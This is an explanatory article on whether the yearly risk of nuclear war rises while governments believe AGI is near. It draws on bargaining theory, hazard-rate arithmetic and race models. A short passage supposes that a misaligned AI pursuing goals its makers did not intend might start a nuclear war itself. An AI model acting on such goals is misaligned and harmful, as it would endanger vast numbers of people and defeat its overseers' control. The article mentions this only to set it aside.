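# Whether nuclear war risk peaks during the approach to transformative AI

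## What is claimed, and the nuclear and AI background

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. It has shaped relations between the great powers since the early Cold War, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Some analysts think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will strain deterrence, and that the strain will be worst in the years when governments believe a rival is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A government that believes this might fear that it could never recover from losing the race, and might take risks it would otherwise refuse.

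The claim concerns the hazard rate of nuclear war, which is the chance that one begins in a given year if it has not begun already. On this view, the rate rises when leaders come to believe that AGI is near and falls once AI's effect on the balance of power has settled. The years in between are the approach window. A peak requires both a rise and a fall, and evidence for the rise is not evidence for the fall. The rate does not have to return to today's level, but it must end up lower than it was inside the window. Because the window opens when leaders believe AGI is near, whether or not it is, a government that wrongly thinks its rival is a year from AGI is inside it, while one that dismisses AGI as science fiction is outside it, however advanced the technology is.

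### How nuclear deterrence works

A state deters a nuclear attack by maintaining a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing such an attack. States get it by making their weapons hard to find, or hard to destroy all at once. Submarines hide in the ocean, trucks move missiles around the countryside, and hardened silos force an attacker to use many warheads. Some states also keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, before incoming warheads land. In *World nuclear forces*, the annual count for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert in this way, nearly all of them Russian or American. Keeping missiles this ready leaves leaders very little time to find out whether a warning is false.

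A disarming first strike is an attack that destroys or disables a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. It has to work against nearly all of those forces at once, on the first attempt. An attack that destroyed 95 percent of an arsenal of 620 warheads, roughly the size of China's, would leave 31. Fewer might reach their targets, since each also needs a surviving missile and someone to give the order, but a handful would be enough to wreck several of the attacker's largest cities.

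Leaders of nuclear powers have so far had no reason to strike first. Let L be the loss a state would suffer from retaliation, q the chance of retaliation, and W the loss its leaders expect if they hold back. Attacking looks better than waiting only if qL is smaller than W and the attack would remove the threat. Between nuclear powers, L is enormous and q is close to one, while W is small in ordinary times. AI could change either side of this comparison. A state with a large lead might hope to lower q, for example by finding its rival's submarines. For a state that is falling behind, W grows as its leaders start to expect permanent defeat. But its q has not changed in the approach window, so a nuclear first strike would still be suicidal, and would look better than waiting only if its leaders thought defeat by AI was about as bad as nuclear destruction. War in those years would more likely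 begin with something smaller, such as sabotage or a conventional attack on a data centre, and escalate to nuclear weapons.

Preventive and pre-emptive attacks are easy to confuse. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger over the coming years, though the rival may have no plan to attack anyone. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it thinks its rival will strike within hours or days. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a common example of prevention, and Israel's air strikes on Egypt in June 1967 are a common example of pre-emption. The claim about AGI starts from a preventive motive, which can lead to a pre-emptive one because a state that expects a preventive attack has its own reason to strike first. Crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, depends partly on what each side believes about the other.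 Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

The term AGI describes what a system can do, while transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The two could arrive years apart because new ideas still have to go through procurement and production. A company might have AGI while its country's armed forces looked much as they had before. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task. Researchers use "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some expect it to be fast, because AI that helps to build its successors could set off a self-reinforcing cycle,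 called an "intelligence explosion".

Definitions of AGI vary, even within a single collection. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, each contributor uses their own. Sarah Kreps means a system that reasons, learns and plans autonomously across many domains, and places it 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage avoids the term, but predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A government advised by Kreps and one advised by Brundage would therefore disagree about whether the approach window had opened.

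In writing about AI, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. A large enough lead in conventional weapons might let a state do this to countries without nuclear arms, but not to a country with an intact second-strike force, which could still destroy the leading state's cities. To dominate the United States, Russia or China, a rival would have to neutralise its retaliatory force or apply pressure that never gives it a clear occasion to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the RAND collection, doubts that AGI will make a reliable first strike possible. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, observes that fear of such a strike could prompt a preventive attack even if the strike is technically infeasible.

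### Who makes the claim

The main source is Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war*. Cotton-Barratt expects the risk of nuclear war, or another all-out global conflict, to increase as the world approaches and passes through AI takeoff. Cotton-Barratt argues that the present peace depends on particular circumstances, which AI able to automate research would change very quickly. The change might leave no peaceful arrangement that every side has an interest in keeping, a situation Cotton-Barratt calls fundamental instability. For example, second-strike forces might become vulnerable, or one state might be about to outmatch the rest of the world and have no credible way to promise restraint.

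Alternatively, leaders may miss an acceptable arrangement that does exist, which the essay calls "failure to navigate". They may misread the strategic position, hold out for terms they wrongly believe are fair, or fail to build trust in an unprecedented arrangement quickly enough. Personal motives can also contribute. A dictator who expects AI to replace human supporters has less to fear from an unpopular war, and a frightened public may insist on national sovereignty when an agreement requires giving some of it up.

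On this account, the risk later falls largely because of AI itself. Cotton-Barratt lists tools that could make peace easier to keep, such as AI-run arms inspections, automated negotiation and artificial arbiters that both sides trust to enforce a treaty. He expects the danger to grow before these tools are capable and trusted enough to help, and thinks building them sooner might shorten the dangerous period. This half of the argument is much thinner than the first, consisting of a list of possible applications and a guess about the order of events.

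The essay also doesn't estimate the hazard rate. Cotton-Barratt suggests that, seen from the outside, rapid AI development might as easily cut the yearly risk tenfold as raise it tenfold. If the present rate is low, the average of those two outcomes is about five times the present rate, so even someone who has no idea whether AI will raise or lower the risk has grounds for concern. This is a reason to worry about AI and nuclear war in general, but it doesn't show when the risk would be highest.

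Kreps identifies a similar period of danger, but for a different reason. She thinks the greatest danger lies in "the ambiguous interim" before AGI, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, rather than in AGI's arrival. She expects the risk to fall afterwards because she thinks AGI could steady crises by helping leaders predict one another. Cotton-Barratt's dangerous period, however, continues through takeoff, when the technology is changing fastest, while Kreps would like AGI to arrive sooner, provided that rivals can observe its development.

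Rendall and colleagues support only part of the claim. They note that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, and they think the United States or China might risk nuclear war to prevent this, especially if the other side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. But they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as long as it remains a theory. If they are right, most of the years before AGI could pass with little added risk of nuclear war, and the risk would rise late and suddenly.

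### Three claims that resemble it

Other worries about AI and nuclear weapons sit close to this one, and evidence for them can look like evidence for it.

The most familiar danger is accidental war. Armed forces might build AI into the systems that warn of attack and transmit launch orders, and a faulty warning or an overtrusted recommendation might then start a war. Kristensen and Korda report that secrecy is high, but that the working assumption is that AI mostly helps with predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and is not used for launch authority, targeting or crisis decisions. This danger does not depend on AGI, and it would remain after someone won the race. It overlaps with the claim in one way, because a race may speed up this automation. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions could appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground,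 with the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might also start a nuclear war itself. Cotton-Barratt sets this possibility aside in a note, saying that the mechanisms are quite different. The timing is probably different too. The AI would have to be capable of starting such a war, so the danger would grow as AI became more capable and might be greatest after AGI has arrived.

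Finally, AI might raise the hazard rate permanently. If new sensors made submarines traceable and no countermeasure ever restored their cover, the yearly risk would rise and not fall back. For the first few years, this step would look identical to a peak, but it calls for a different policy. Buying time and getting through a bad decade is a sensible plan only if the risk will later fall.

### Where things stand in late 2026

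Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda estimate that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 percent of them Russian or American. No treaty now limits those two arsenals. New START, which according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, expired on 5 February 2026. That left both countries without limits for the first time in more than half a century, as Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. Six months later the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), reported that Russia had offered to keep the old limits, that the United States wanted a better deal that included China, and that no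 dialogue was under way. The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and made no plan for arms-control talks.

China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, to about 620 warheads by SIPRI's estimate. The Pentagon's December 2025 report, as summarised by Breaking Defense (2025), has China on track for more than 1,000 by 2030. Even that would be only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese sources to dispute the view, held by many in Washington, that China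 is sprinting toward parity, and argues that the size of the force has followed its leaders' judgement of who the main adversary is. China still stores most of its warheads apart from their missiles. Kristensen and Korda think that it may now have deployed a few, perhaps up to 34, and that these deployments and an early-warning system still in development are apparently meant to strengthen its ability to retaliate. All this makes the claim about AGI harder to test. The hazard rate could well rise in the late 2020s for reasons unrelated to AI, so a rise would not by itself show that the AI race was to blame.

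AI has advanced enough that believing AGI is near is no longer unusual, though superintelligence is still hypothetical. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, say that AI coding agents have taken on a crucial role in building AI, and that this is arguably an early stage of the self-reinforcing cycle. They report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few believe it already exists.

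## How a temporary rise in yearly risk adds up

Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, warns that even a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of nuclear war adds up over the long term. Over a century, it comes to nearly 10 percent. A temporary rise complicates the calculation because the yearly risk is no longer constant.

Engineers who study how machines fail have a standard formula for this, which NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the American standards agency, derives from the hazard rate. If h₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, h₂ the rate in the second, and so on, the chance that a nuclear war begins at some point in n years is

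chance of war = 1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ))

The sum inside the brackets is the total hazard. When the total is small, the chance of war is almost equal to it. As the total grows, the chance falls further below it, because a first nuclear war can begin only if none has happened yet. A total hazard of 0.1 gives a chance of 9.5 percent, and a total of 1 gives 63 percent.

### Height, width and date

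A peak has a height (how far the yearly rate rises), a width (how many years it stays up) and a date. Height and width determine how much hazard the peak adds. An extra 2.5 percentage points a year for six years adds 0.15 to the total hazard, as does an extra 1.25 points a year for twelve years. The date determines how long governments have to prepare and whether the peak falls within the period in question. Width and date depend on AI timelines, takeoff speed and leads.

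Whether a shorter window would be safer depends on where the risk comes from. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* credits Nick Bostrom with separating state risks, which grow with the time spent in a situation, from step risks, which come from moving between situations. Fear of a rival's progress looks like a state risk, since a government that is frightened for ten years has about twice as many chances to act rashly as one frightened for five. The moment when one side pulls decisively ahead is closer to a step risk, so slowing that transition would spread the danger over more years without necessarily reducing it.

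### A peak need not contain most of the risk

Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly rate is 0.5 percent for four years, 3 percent for the six years of the approach window, and 0.5 percent for the next twenty years. The three periods contribute 0.02, 0.18 and 0.10, so the total hazard is 0.30 and the chance of war over the 30 years is 26 percent. The table compares this with a case with no peak and one where the rate settles at 1 percent after the window.

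| Before (4 years) | Window (6 years) | Afterwards (20 years) | Total hazard | Chance of war | Window's share of hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.15 | 14% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.30 | 26% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 3% | 1% | 0.40 | 33% | 45% |

People who say that nuclear risk peaks during the approach to AGI may mean that the yearly rate is highest in those years, or that most of the century's risk falls in them. If the rate is 3 percent during the approach and then settles at 1 percent, it peaks in those years, but more than half of the total hazard falls outside them.

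A few years are less likely to hold most of the risk over a longer period. If the example begins in 2027 and the rate stays at 0.5 percent from the end of the window until 2100, the window's share drops from 60 to 35 percent. For the window to hold more than half of the hazard, the later rate would have to average less than 0.25 percent. So anyone who thinks most of this century's danger lies in the approach window is also predicting that the yearly risk in the decades afterwards will average no more than half of what it was before the window.

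Later risk also matters only if a nuclear war has not already begun, and in the example there is an 18 percent chance that one has by the end of the tenth year. The window therefore accounts for a larger share of the chance of war than of the hazard. If the rate settles at 1 percent, those shares are 49 and 45 percent. Removing the peak is also a little less valuable than it looks, because some worlds that avoid war in the window have one later. Keeping the rate at 0.5 percent during the window would lower the 30-year chance of war from 33 to 22 percent if the later rate is 1 percent, and from 26 to 14 percent if the later rate is 0.5 percent.

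### What the rate might be today

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed estimate of the starting rate. They surveyed 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They asked how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median expert said 5 percent, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1 to 18.5 percent. The median superforecaster said 1 percent, and the middle half of that group's answers ran from 0.15 to 2.3 percent.

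Spread evenly over the 21 years from the survey to 2045, the experts' median comes to about 0.24 percent a year and the superforecasters' to about 0.05 percent. The middle half of the experts' estimates runs from 0.05 to almost 1 percent a year. The 0.5 percent in the example is therefore on the high side, though it covers any nuclear war, including one that kills far fewer than 10 million people. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* reports forecasters' estimate of a 0.35 percent chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022, a single tense year.

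The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for forecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within one to six months, and very few of their experts came from East Asia, which matters for a question about China and the United States.

The historical record doesn't settle the matter either. As NIST explains, the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures there have been, not on how long the test has run, and nuclear deterrence has run for 81 years without a failure. The chance of getting through those years would be 44 percent at a constant risk of 1 percent a year and 92 percent at 0.1 percent, so neither rate makes the record surprising. A Lancet commission on threats to health met the same difficulty this year when it looked for odds of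 human extinction. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the commission had no historical record to model and took its figures from a 2022 forecasting tournament.

The survey is also an imperfect baseline because the experts' forecasts may already include the trouble they expected from AI before 2045, and averaging over 21 years would flatten any peak they had in mind. Even so, if the example begins in 2027, it implies a 21 percent chance of nuclear war by 2045, which is higher than three quarters of the experts' forecasts. The survey's threshold of 10 million deaths explains some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

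### Where the extra risk would come from

The 3 percent in the example is only a guess until someone breaks it into parts. Analysts of nuclear risk often work this way. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, build their model from 14 scenarios, which differ in whether a state intends a first strike, whether a crisis or conventional war comes before it, and whether there is a false alarm. Bunn traces a path from peace to crisis, to conflict, to nuclear use. For the approach window, the extra hazard in a given year can be written as

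extra hazard = B × A × N + M

B is the chance that a state's leaders think a rival is close to a decisive lead. A is the yearly chance that leaders who believe this will attack, whether by sabotage, a conventional strike or something worse. N is the chance that such an attack turns into nuclear war. M covers crises that start with a misreading and end in nuclear war, although nobody had decided to attack over AI. For example, a government might mistake an accident at a data centre for sabotage.

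Leaving M aside, if B is 0.3, A is 0.05 and N is 0.2, the extra hazard is 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points a year. If B is 0.5, A is 0.25 and N is still 0.2, it is 2.5 points, which added to the baseline of 0.5 percent gives the 3 percent in the example. The lower extra hazard would raise the 30-year chance of war only from 14 to 15 percent. A reasonable person could hold either set of assumptions, yet the extra hazards differ by a factor of about eight, mostly because of A.

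The higher figure is a larger increase than it looks, because a race between the United States and China would mainly affect the risk of war between those two countries. When Williams and colleagues asked which rivalry would be the main cause of a nuclear catastrophe if one occurred, the typical expert gave this one a chance of only 10 to 15 percent. With a worldwide risk of 0.5 percent a year, that would put the present risk between the two at 0.05 to 0.075 percent a year. An extra 0.3 points would raise it to between five and seven times its present level, and an extra 2.5 points to roughly 35 to 50 times. The prospect of permanent defeat might cause the larger increase, but a somewhat tenser version of today's rivalry probably would not.

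Hardly anyone has published numbers for these factors. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's essay on mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), comes close. MAIM is a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would use hostile action to delay American AI by at least six months. If China does so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together these estimates imply a 17 percent chance that China acts and the United States refuses to back down.

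These chances cover the whole contest, so they need converting before going into the formula. A 60 percent chance of action over six years is equivalent to an A of about 0.15, between the two values above. The 70 percent is not quite B, because Chinese leaders could expect American superintelligence to ruin them and still believe it was decades away.

Delaney also counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage as hostile action, and considers them much more likely than missile strikes. Including them raises A, but it should also lower N, since few cyberattacks would lead to nuclear war. With B at 0.7 and A at 0.15, an N of 0.2 adds 2.1 points a year, while an N of 0.02 adds only 0.2. Combining an A that includes hacking with an N estimated for missile strikes alone would therefore overstate the added risk.

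B also differs from the other factors because it tends to persist. Leaders who think a rival is close to a decisive lead this year will probably still think so next year. A B of 0.5 is therefore more realistically treated as an even chance of 5 extra percentage points of risk in every year of the window and an even chance of none, rather than a steady 2.5. The extra chance of war over six years is about the same either way, at 13 or 14 percent, but good evidence about what leaders believe could double that estimate or remove most of it.

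### Why a peak would be hard to recognise

If the window passed without a nuclear war, that would be only weak evidence against a peak, though many people would conclude that the warnings had been wrong. Even at a risk of 3 percent a year, the chance of getting through six years without a nuclear war is 84 percent, compared with 97 percent at the ordinary rate of 0.5 percent. Analysts would have to judge whether risk had peaked from crises, near misses and changes in expert forecasts, all of which can have other causes.

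Taiwan is the most obvious of these. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues put the chance of a Chinese invasion by 2030 at 25 percent, and thought an invasion would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by about 2.3. An invasion would therefore raise the median forecast for 2045 from 5 to about 11.5 percent. If all the added risk fell within three years of the invasion, it would be 2.4 points a year. That is almost exactly the higher result from the formula, and the risk would arise at about the same time and between the same two countries. However, only 36 experts answered this question, and their multiplier reflects what they would infer from an invasion as well as what it would cause. The two dangers could also increase each other. Delaney suggests that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun over Taiwan.

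Growing arsenals could exaggerate or hide a peak in risk. According to the Global Challenges Foundation (2025), experts believe the world's total number of warheads is about to rise, and China has broken off arms-control talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. More Chinese warheads might alarm Washington, but they might also make Chinese retaliation more certain and a first strike less tempting, which would offset some of the risk from an AI race.

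Existing AI could also raise the yearly risk during the same period. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. By contrast, a rise caused by fear of AGI should follow news about AI progress and appear mainly between the countries leading the race, with little change between India and Pakistan, for example.

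Forecasts can also make risk appear to peak when it doesn't. If forecasters give a probability for each year in which the first nuclear war might begin, the early years will look more dangerous even when the hazard rate is constant, because a first war in year 30 requires 29 years of peace. At a constant 3 percent, the chance that the first war begins in year 1 is 3 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for year 30. To reveal a real peak, forecasters have to estimate how likely war is in each year if none has begun before it.

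## Why an expected shift in power can lead to war

The size of any peak depends heavily on A, the yearly chance that leaders who think a rival is close to a decisive lead will attack. Fear alone does not explain why they would. A war between nuclear powers would leave both worse off than almost any settlement, so two governments that understand this should be able to agree on terms they both prefer to fighting. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of why states sometimes fail to agree, and the claim about AGI depends on that theory.

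### The puzzle of costly wars

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen when both sides know that fighting will harm them. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would do each of them harm equal to 0.1. War is then worth 0.4 to each side, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.4 to war. The range of acceptable deals is as wide as the harm to the two sides added together. Nuclear weapons make that harm enormous, and should therefore make a deal easier to find.

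Several familiar accounts of war do not explain why the two sides don't agree on the likely result beforehand and avoid the losses of fighting. One is that no world government exists to stop states from fighting, and another is that leaders sometimes expect to gain more from a war than they lose. A third is that a declining state attacks before it is too late. But a rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it should be willing to offer concessions, now and later, to avoid one.

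Fearon finds two explanations for war that apply even if leaders are rational. First, states may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. This matters for AI because outsiders cannot easily see how advanced a laboratory's work is. Second, states may face a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal they prefer to war, but at least one of them would have a reason to break it later.

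A third possible cause of war is that the thing in dispute cannot be divided, which seems to describe an AI race, since only one state can be first. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that disputes over indivisible prizes are also commitment problems. Two states could in principle avoid the destruction of a war by holding a lottery for the prize, with the same odds as the war, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

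### Promises that a stronger state would break

A rising state would like to promise that it will not exploit its strength later. Nobody can enforce the promise, and once the state is strong it will do better by breaking it. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while the odds are still reasonable. As Fearon points out, it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the rising state is stronger, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

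Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States after taking Kuwait, or even Saudi Arabia, but control of so much oil would have given Iraq a lot of leverage. German leaders had a similar worry about Russia in 1914. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have pushed much harder in the Balkans, and Germany could not have relied on a Russian promise of restraint. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

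This problem can arise even between states that understand each other perfectly, so better communication doesn't solve it. Chinese leaders might believe that the present American government has no wish to dominate China, and still expect some later government to use its advantage. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. It calls such a war pre-emptive, though the usual term is preventive.

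### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year for ever. Each values a benefit next year at 0.9 times the same benefit this year (a discount factor of 0.9), so the whole stream is worth 10 today. One state's power is declining, and it would win a war now with probability 0.5. The winner would get the whole stream, so war now is worth 5 to the declining state, minus its losses from the fighting.

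If the declining state stays at peace, the most that its rival can give it this year is the entire 1. From next year the rival is stronger and sets the terms, offering only enough to make fighting unattractive. So

value of peace = 1 + 0.9 × (the best it can secure from next year)

Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 1. The declining state now has a 0.5 chance of winning, so attacking now is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If its chance is about to fall to 0.45, fighting next year would be worth 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, so its rival will have to leave it with that much. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, and the state stays at peace. If its chance is about to fall to 0.05, fighting next year would be worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so its rival can take everything. Peace is then worth only 1, and the state attacks.

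A better deal exists in the second case. If the declining state received 0.45 a year forever, it would have 4.5 and its rival would have 5.5, and both would prefer this to a war worth 4 to each. But next year the rival could get 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 by fighting, so it would not settle for 5.5.

Fearon's general condition for a preventive attack is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where δ is the discount factor, c is the declining state's cost of war, and p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and next year. With the numbers above, the declining state attacks if its own chance of winning is about to drop below about 0.43. That is a small drop. It is enough because the war is cheap, costing a tenth of everything in dispute, and because the rising state drives the hardest bargain it can.

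Powell relaxes the assumption about hard bargaining and looks at the most that a rising state could credibly offer. It would never accept less than it could get by fighting, which next year would be 8.5 out of 10. That leaves at most 1.5 for the declining state, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35, still less than 4. In general, war follows when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, meaning the value that the two sides save by not fighting:

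0.9 × (what the rising state could get by fighting next year) − (what it could get by fighting now) > surplus

In the example, a war now would give each side 4 out of a possible 10, so the surplus is 2. The left side is 0.05 if the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.45, and 3.65 if it falls to 0.05. On these more generous terms, the tipping point is about 0.23 rather than 0.43.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning drops from 0.5 to 0.05 in one year, it attacks, but if the same drop is spread evenly over nine years, it never does. Even against the hardest bargainer, a year of concessions is always worth more than the five percentage points it loses that year. This may be why ordinary economic growth so rarely leads to preventive war. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid economic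 shifts in power as exceedingly rare. Someone who expects AI to cause a preventive war is predicting one of these rare shifts.

### First strikes, concessions and the cost of keeping up

The same mechanism can produce a pre-emptive attack. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. In Powell's version, a state that keeps talking hands its opponent the advantage of striking first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. A deal becomes impossible if that advantage is larger than what the two sides together would lose by fighting. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often rules out a deal by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the value of attacking first, they did not think that one side would always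 want to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. A first-strike advantage more often makes other causes of war worse by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

Negotiations over AI could face a related difficulty, because countries would be bargaining over computing power, which is also a source of future strength. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The two countries went to war. Fearon later proved, in work that Powell summarises, that states can keep making such concessions without fighting as long as small ones cause only small changes in power. War can follow when one concession causes a large jump in power. A gradual limit on chips might therefore be negotiable, while a limit that decided which country reached an intelligence explosion first might not.

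Powell also describes a route to war that requires no shift in power. Staying safe costs money every year, and a state may decide that one war would be cheaper than an endless arms race. In the example, suppose the declining state could keep half of the stakes forever by spending 0.3 a year to keep up. Those payments are worth 3 today, which reduces the value of peace from 5 to 2, so a war worth 4 looks better. A long AI race could create this motive even if neither side ever pulled ahead.

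### What nuclear costs do to the argument

The discussion so far has assumed that war destroys a tenth of the stakes. According to Powell, a preventive war is rational for states that care about the future almost as much as the present if s(1 − d) > d, where s is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning and d is the share of the stakes that war destroys. A state that starts with an even chance of winning can lose at most 0.5, so preventive war is rational for it only if war would destroy less than a third of the stakes. If war would destroy half or more, no shift in power is large enough to make it rational. A nuclear war would destroy far more than half, along with many things that were never in dispute.

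The worked example gives a similar answer if losing the AI race leaves a state with nothing. Of the 10 units in dispute, peace is then worth 1 to that state, and war now is worth 5 minus the losses from fighting. Attacking is better than peace only if those losses are below 4, or 40 percent of the total.

The answer changes if leaders believe that defeat would be worse than getting nothing. Suppose they expect subjugation and value it at −10, while winning everything is worth 10. Peace is then worth 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, and leaders would prefer to attack at any cost up to 13, which is more than the entire prize is worth.

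Even this limit is generous to the attacker, because it assumes that an attack has a 50% chance of success and that a failed attack leaves the state with nothing rather than something worse. The table shows the limits under other assumptions.

| If the rival wins the race | If the attack fails | Highest cost at which attacking pays, with an even chance of success | The same, with a one-in-ten chance |
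|---|---|---|---|
| State gets nothing (0) | State gets nothing (0) | 4 | Never pays |
| Subjugation (−10) | State gets nothing (0) | 13 | 9 |
| Subjugation (−10) | Subjugation (−10) | 8 | Never pays |

A state that expects to be subjugated whether or not it attacks has little to gain from an attack that is unlikely to succeed, so despair does not necessarily make attacking rational.

An attack on a rival's data centres would probably delay its progress rather than end the race, which lowers the limits further. In the example, an attack certain to delay subjugation by one year would be worth 1.8, and one that delayed it by three years would be worth 4.9. If losing the race meant getting nothing, a one-year delay would be worth 0.9.

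All this makes a deliberate nuclear attack look irrational in nearly every case, but a smaller attack that might escalate can still look worthwhile. Suppose nuclear war would mean a loss of 50, five times the value of everything in dispute. A conventional strike with a 20 percent chance of leading to nuclear war has an expected loss of 10. That is too much for a state that expects to be left with nothing, but acceptable to one that expects subjugation and has an even chance of winning outright. An act of sabotage with a 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear war has an expected loss of 1, less than the 1.8 that a year's delay is worth to a state facing subjugation. Each act of sabotage might look sensible to the government that ordered it, but ten of them would together carry an 18 percent chance of nuclear war.

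Fearon's reading of 1914 fits this pattern. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. Fear of Russia's growth did not produce the war by itself, but it made Berlin much more willing to risk one. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares serious conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side could simply win, and those between nuclear powers to auctions, which go to the side willing to run the higher risk of escalation. An expected shift in power could make both sides willing to run a higher risk.

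The claim about AGI therefore depends on what leaders believe about defeat. A state that expects to lose markets, influence or even its place as a great power has good reason to spend heavily, steal secrets and perhaps commit sabotage that is unlikely to escalate. To run a large risk of nuclear war, its leaders would have to believe, rightly or wrongly, that defeat threatened the state's survival and that attacking gave them a real chance of preventing it.

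### Models of the AGI race

Three recent models apply game theory directly to AGI. The simplest comes from RAND. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that choose once, at the same time, between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to some lower number x. Both countries bear a shared cost if either accelerates. Racing is the best choice whatever the rival does if

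(0.5 − x) × (first mover's payoff − second mover's payoff) > shared cost

For example, if being first is worth 12, being second is worth 2 and x is 0.3, racing is the best choice whenever the shared cost is below 2. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race although both would be better off if neither did. If the shared cost is above 2, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Mutual racing is stable because a country whose rival is racing will bear the shared cost anyway and gains by joining in.

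This condition concerns speed, and the model gives neither country the option of attacking. War enters only as part of the shared cost, which includes the risk that instability between great powers escalates to conflict, so greater fear of war makes both countries more likely to hold back. The model also assumes that coming second has a positive payoff and that both governments agree on the prizes and the dangers, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real governments may see these differently.

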